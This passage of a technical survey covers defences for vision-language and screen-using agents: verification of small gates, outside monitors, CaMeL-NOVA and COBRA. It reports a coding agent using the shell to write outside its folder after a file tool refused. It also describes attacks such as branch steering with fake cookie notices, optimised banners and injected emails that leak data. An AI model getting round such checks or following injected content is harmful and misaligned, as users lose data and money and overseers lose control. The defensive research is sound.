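where Ŝ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the encoder's features withstand noise. With σ = 0.25 and a very good score of 0.99, R is about 0.41. A cosine similarity of 0.5 still allows the features to turn by 60 degrees, which could easily be enough to carry them across a gate's threshold.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that certification suits individual perception components best, and that certifying a whole model, including how it combines image and text and follows instructions, remains difficult.

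### What exact verifiers can handle

Smoothing replaces the original classifier with a noisy vote, whereas exact verifiers analyse the network itself. They either prove the property or find an input that breaks it. They track the range of values that each neuron can take when the input varies within given limits. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If its input could have either sign, the verifier may have to consider both cases, so k such neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ combinations. Modern tools rule out most of these without examining them individually.

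*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2026 round of the field's annual competition. The table gives some results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Correct class everywhere in a box of 30-number vectors | 418 proved, 662 disproved |
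| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class when between one pixel and the whole image changes | 18 of 18 proved |

The vision transformers are the closest to a VLM's encoder but are more than 5,000 times smaller than the one in *GroundAnything*. They have two or three layers, classify images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, and get about 60% right. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed this test and left out the pictures that a simpler method could easily verify, so the tool's result of 123 out of 200 understates what it can do. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the set contains almost no cases with a known counterexample, so it can't be used to check whether a tool's proofs are wrong.

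The result for VGG16 shows that the number of parameters isn't the only limit. If only one pixel changes, most neurons probably keep the same sign, and few cases remain to check. Ladner and colleagues don't state how large the changes were.

Stability against larger changes is hard to prove, even for networks trained to be easy to certify. On the same small images, the best such network in the competition's report classified 57.2% correctly, but only 35.5% were both correct and provably stable against changes of 8/255. For changes of 2/255, a different network did best, with 83.5% correct and 66.0% both correct and provably stable.

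Verifiers can also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. As a longer-term goal, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that other programs can check. Better tools may arrive quickly, since the runner-up, vibecheck, took two months to build with an AI coding assistant, but users will still have to specify the property to verify.

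### What interpretability can add

Interpretability research could help engineers choose that property, because it can show where to put a gate and which quantities the gate should examine. For example, Serra and colleagues' patching experiment is good causal evidence that Chameleon's end-of-image vector matters, but it covers only the tested pictures.

Running more random tests gives limited assurance against an attacker. If a gate makes no mistakes on 10,000 random pictures, its error rate on pictures from the same source is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But an attacker can search for any pictures on which the gate still fails, or use a kind of picture that the tests didn't include. For example, the later entry points of Qwen3-VL-32B seemed unimportant until Du and colleagues blurred the main input.

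Some statements about a learned mechanism hold for every input. For example, Steinberg and Gal's projection removes the chosen text directions whatever the picture shows. But the models could still read some text afterwards, so those directions didn't carry all the information the models use to read. To turn a causal account into a proof, researchers would have to bound the combined effect of everything the account leaves out, for all pictures.

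### A small gate on a forced cut

A designer could avoid verifying the whole model by making the check a small, separate network. Attention masks would force all image information through one cut, as with the forced gate at the end-of-image token. A network of a few thousand weights, trained separately and then frozen, would take the vector at the cut as input and determine what may continue to the text. No source cited here tests this design, but existing results indicate what an engineer could prove about it.

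The wiring is the easier part to verify. The induction used for the span veto also shows that two pictures of the same size that produce the same gate output produce the same states at every text position. If the gate replaces a blocked picture with a fixed vector, that picture can influence the text only through the fact that the gate blocked it.

The engineer could also verify the gate's own decisions. The sentence classifiers in the competition are about the right size for a gate, with 128 hidden neurons, and their proposers suggest using verified models as filters for larger language systems. The two best tools settled all 1,080 questions about these classifiers, with a limit of 20 seconds per question. Another part of the competition checked safety properties over the entire permitted input range of networks with only two to six inputs, and three tools settled all 12 cases. A single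 end-of-image vector in Chameleon-7B has 4,096 numbers, so the designer would have to compress it heavily to get near six inputs.

A proof that the gate blocks every vector in a region doesn't establish that every picture with an attack lands in that region, because the unverified encoder determines where each picture lands. In the sentence test, each box enclosed the vectors of several rewordings of one sentence. The classifier got at least one point wrong in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, even though its developers had trained it to resist such errors. Some of the misclassified points may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. Boxes drawn around the vectors of pictures would have the same problems.

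Xia and colleagues' bound could close part of this gap. If the gate took the smoothed encoder's features as direct input, an engineer could try to prove that it gives the same verdict for every feature vector within the certified angle. Together, the two proofs would cover the path from pixels to verdict, but only for changes as small as those in the smoothing examples. If the gate were deeper in the language model, the engineer would also need bounds for all the layers before it.

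A more useful property may be a limit on what the gate can output. If the gate outputs only an invoice total, as a whole number of dollars below one million, an engineer could prove that no picture can do more than choose that number, however the attacker designed it. For an agent that operates a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the gate could output just the coordinates of a single point, which is about 21 bits. The proof would not guarantee that the total is correct or that the point is on the button the user wanted, because an unverified network would still read the total and find the button.

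## Checks placed outside the model

Checking an agent's actions avoids the problem of specifying what a picture shows. The model can look at the whole screenshot, and external software checks each action the model then attempts. A web request has a destination and labelled fields, so the software can compare it with a list of what the task requires without interpreting any pixels.

### Why the monitor should be outside

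*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents such as Claude Code with operating systems. Of 116 mechanisms in operating-system textbooks, 65 had no counterpart in the agents, and most of those were protections. In these agents, the user's request, the text of a web page and the output of a tool all reach the same model, and whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority. The third-party apps in ChatGPT also share a single chat context. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) demonstrates that a malicious app can write text into that context that makes the model send another app a hotel search for the wrong city.

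Li and colleagues judge defences by Anderson's three requirements. A rule in the prompt fails all of them, because the model may not follow it, injected text can override it, and nobody can verify its effect on a neural network. Code outside the model can run every time and can be kept out of the attacker's reach. They conclude that a sandbox that limits which files and connections the whole agent can use meets all three.

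Their audit compares prompt text with outside code and doesn't cover the model's internals, so it doesn't rate a gate on activations. By the same reasoning, an exact attention mask belongs with outside code, because the serving software imposes it regardless of what the model computes. A learned gate is closer to a monitor that is itself a model, which they trust less.

They also call placement outside the model "necessary but not sufficient", and two of their experiments show why. The first tested where coding agents check file access. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the least restrictive permission mode. This check was outside the model but did not cover the command shell. In all five runs with a real model, the model used the shell to write outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

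In the second experiment, Li and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex CLI, which can have a second model approve actions. When they simulated failures of that model, such as a dropped connection, both products blocked the action every time. But the approving model reads the text of the action, which the agent writes, and in Codex CLI it also reads tool output and the agent's justification. The researchers didn't try to write text that would win approval for a harmful action, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could. They also didn't test any screen-using agents.

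### What a monitor can guarantee

Proving that a monitor works requires a definition of what it should prevent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives one for leaks of private data and proves its results in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Noninterference would be too strict a definition, because an assistant that uses the user's calendar to answer meeting requests reveals private data by design.

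Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell two values of the user's data apart, the attacker could also do so using the reference agent, perhaps with a different input. An email that says "send your calendar" passes this test, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the calendar too. An email that also asks for a password reset code fails, because no email makes the reference agent send one.

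The definition can count an agent as secure even when an injection makes it leak more than the reference agent does. Suppose the reference agent tells the attacker whether a guessed PIN is right. An agent that an injection causes to send the whole PIN still counts as secure, because for any two PINs, some guess tells them apart. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rejects this case.

The main theorem concerns a fence, a rule by which the monitor withdraws tools. The monitor must withdraw every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, and must never give them back. The agent is then relatively secure whatever its plan. The theorem covers injections that each ask for a single call, a model that obeys them on a schedule set in advance, and an attacker who sees the agent's messages but not their timing. It also relies on seven assumptions about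 the software:

| Assumption | What must hold | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | An interpreter runs the plan, not the model | The model redirects an email that the plan was going to send |
| Complete mediation | The model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor | The agent uses a browser that the monitor doesn't control |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted content enters the context only after the monitor allows it | A page loads before the fence takes effect |
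| Silent denials | The attacker can't see refusals | An error message reveals one |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the agent's internal steps | Displaying a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content | An injected instruction survives in long-term memory |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to sources that the plan trusts | Outsiders can add invitations to the user's calendar |

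A monitor that withdraws tools once an agent reads untrusted content suits a screen-using agent badly. The agent's first screenshot already counts as untrusted, so it would lose most of its tools before its first click. User approval lets an agent keep a tool for longer, but if the user approves the next email whatever it says, an injection can use that approval to send private data. Approving the exact text ensures that only that text can go out, although its timing may still reveal something.

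The theory also requires the agent to have a plan before it reads anything untrusted. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every action as it goes, which is how most screen-using agents work. Dongol also excludes injections that make an agent cause harm without leaking data.

### A planner that never sees the screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a screen-using agent that does have such a plan. Their design, CaMeL-NOVA, adapts CaMeL, a defence for text-based agents that separates planning from reading:

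1. A planning model receives the user's request but never the screen. It writes a complete program, with branches for the situations the agent may meet.
2. An interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from the screen, the interpreter asks a second model, which sees the screenshot. This model can describe the screen or give the coordinates of a button.
4. To choose a branch, the interpreter has a model compare the description with a condition in the program, such as "a cookie notice is visible". The result is OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.

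The answers go into the program's variables and never reach the planner, so text on the screen can't add an action to the plan. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

The plan has to cover many possible situations. For the request "Browse the natural products database", the planner wrote separate branches for an open website, an empty browser tab and the desktop. The average plan has about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, a benchmark for text-based agents.

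The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The table covers tasks that each model had already solved as an ordinary agent, which looks at the screen before every step.

| Model that sees the screen | Tasks it had solved alone | Solved with the first plan | Solved with at least one of five plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

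Foerster and colleagues report retaining up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but only when the agent has five attempts and someone can tell which one worked. With only the first plan, the agent kept 28%. They also report an improvement of up to 19% for small models, but this compares three attempts with one. On the 339 tasks the benchmark can score automatically, UI-TARS solved 60 as an ordinary agent and 51 with its first plan.

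The quality of the planner seems to matter most. Nine planners working with the same UI-TARS model each solved between 4 and 12 of 17 tasks, and GPT-5 did best, so newer planners may lose less performance.

### Branch steering

The program still acts on whatever the second model reports about the screen. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker causes a false report so that the program takes a branch the plan permits but the situation doesn't call for.

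Many plans include a step that looks for a cookie notice and clicks its button. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The model that processes the screen returned the coordinates of the fake button, the interpreter clicked there as planned, and the browser opened the attacker's page. The planner couldn't restrict the step to genuine notices because it has no information about which page the agent is on.

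In a second attack, they optimised the pixels of a banner on a medical website. The program sent UI-TARS an instruction to find the site's natural products database. UI-TARS instead returned the position of a link to a particular drug, with the explanation that the drug was a natural product. Neither the position nor the explanation showed that the banner was involved.

Control-flow integrity still limits the damage. One false answer is enough to send the agent to the wrong site or into a dead end. But to steal money, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a payment and must falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button.

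### COBRA: constraints on each branch

A click at given coordinates can open a preview or confirm a payment, so permission to click means little. The web request that follows shows what the click did. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, therefore check requests instead of clicks. Their system, COBRA, keeps the blind planner and adds three steps:

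1. Before the agent sees the screen, the planner attaches constraints to each branch. They list the sites it may contact, the operations it may perform there and the values it may send.
2. When the program enters a branch, COBRA activates that branch's constraints. It removes them when the program leaves.
3. Two proxies inspect every outgoing web request and every call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and external tools. They block anything that violates the active constraints.

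If the constraints allow $40 in a request's price field, for example, the proxy blocks a request with $80 in that field.

The researchers also built STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks with 199 attack cases. Ordinary agents and CaMeL-NOVA can run 74 of these cases. The attacks succeeded in 90.5% of them against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against CaMeL-NOVA, so blind planning alone hardly helped. None of the 199 attacks succeeded against the complete COBRA. When the researchers switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 174 succeeded. The success rate was between 55% and 100% in every group, as these examples show:

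| Protection switched off | Attack cases | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on values in request fields | 26 | 100% |
| Limits on sites and operations | 24 | 100% |
| Removal of permissions when a branch ends | 10 | 100% |
| Separation of the plan from screen content | 9 | 67% |
| Requirement that important values come from a trusted source | 33 | 55% |

Where the rate stayed below 100%, another protection usually blocked the remaining attacks.

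The 0% result shows that the parts work as designed, but the same researchers designed both the attacks and the defence. A weaker point is that a language model writes the constraints, and a proxy enforces them even when they are wrong. The researchers checked the constraints by hand in 30 cases and found them right in 28. In one of the other two, the constraints blocked an operation that the user had authorised, and in the other they allowed an unauthorised one.

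COBRA also needs a description of each site's operations. Without these descriptions, it blocked the five attacks in WASP, an older benchmark, that contacted other sites, but all 14 attacks within the same site succeeded. In one of these, the user wanted to comment on an issue on the code-hosting site GitLab, and the attack added an access key there instead. With the descriptions, COBRA blocked all 19 attacks. Few sites publish such descriptions, and the researchers' program for generating them found every required operation for 18 of 25 web tasks.

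COBRA reduces usefulness moderately. It blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 STEER-Bench runs without an attack. On a broader set of 361 desktop tasks, with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. UI-TARS solved 23.5% alone and 36.8% with GPT-5 as its planner.

### What an outside check inherits

For actions, a design like COBRA can meet all of Anderson's requirements. The proxies check every request on the channels they cover, content on the screen can't change the constraints, and the comparison is simple enough to verify. Covering every channel takes more work, because an email program may send messages without a web request and a desktop program can write files directly.

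The proxies can't check whether the agent has read the screen correctly. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes if they cost less than $50, and the shop's checkout request contains only the item number. An advertisement beside the product leads the model to report a price of $40 when the real price is $80. The program takes the branch that buys the shoes, and the proxy receives an ordinary, permitted purchase request. COBRA tries to avoid such cases by asking the user for clarification before it starts, but to do this it has to recognise that the condition depends on untrusted content.

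| What the attacker falsifies | Can the proxy catch it? |
|---|---|
| The site that a click leads to | Yes, if the branch doesn't permit that site |
| A recipient named in a request field | Yes, if the constraints name the right recipient |
| A price that appears only on the screen | No |
| The meaning of a comment the agent may post | No |
| The answer that selects between two permitted actions | No |

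Dongol proves a related result about leaks. In one example, a plan sends the attacker either 1 or 0, depending on what a second model reports. Both numbers are public, so a monitor that looks for private data lets them through. But if an injection makes the report depend on the user's private notes, the choice of number reveals something about the notes. As in branch steering, the attacker controls which permitted action the plan takes.

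### Whether an internal gate would help

Adding a gate inside the seeing model could help catch false perceptions, because the gate would have access to both the answer and the activations that produced it. An outside monitor receives only the answer. In the attack on the medical website, the click and the explanation both looked plausible, so a checker that examined only those had little evidence that anything was wrong. A gate could test whether the banner's image tokens had determined the answer, although none of the studies of outside monitors tried this.

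Even an unreliable gate could make some attacks harder. If each false answer independently had a one-half chance of being caught, an attack that needed two false answers would get past the gate a quarter of the time. An attacker who adapts to the gate would probably do better.

The closest evidence comes from checks that Foerster and colleagues placed around the model that sees the screen. One check used a second model to compare the first model's answers with the page's underlying structure. It flagged 6 of 10 fake cookie notices in standard advertisements and raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. A stronger version added a different model that examined the screenshot. It flagged 5 of 10 notices in a more flexible type of advertisement, with false alarms on 3 of 17 tasks. The optimised banner got past both versions. Neither version read activations, so these figures indicate how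 hard the task is but don't measure how well a gate would do it.

The argument against a gate without a guarantee is that it can lead to misplaced trust. In their survey of coding agents, Li and colleagues regard an unreliable protection as more dangerous than a missing one, because the system appears protected. An operator who trusts the gate might stop asking users to approve payments. The attacker also supplies the pixels that the gate checks, and the AdaptiveVPI tests showed how easily an attacker can adapt to a detector. If the browser can identify the advertisement, a simpler solution is for it to blank out that part of the screenshot before any model processes it.

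If the gate can only stop actions that the outside monitor would have allowed, a mistaken verdict can't authorise anything new. It can still cause false alarms, which an attacker may provoke deliberately, and a visible refusal can leak information. In Dongol's example, an injection requests a permitted page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden one otherwise, so the attacker learns the secret from whether the request goes through. The risk is greater if the gate's approval can relax the outside constraints, because an attacker who fools the gate then gains permissions that those constraints would have denied.
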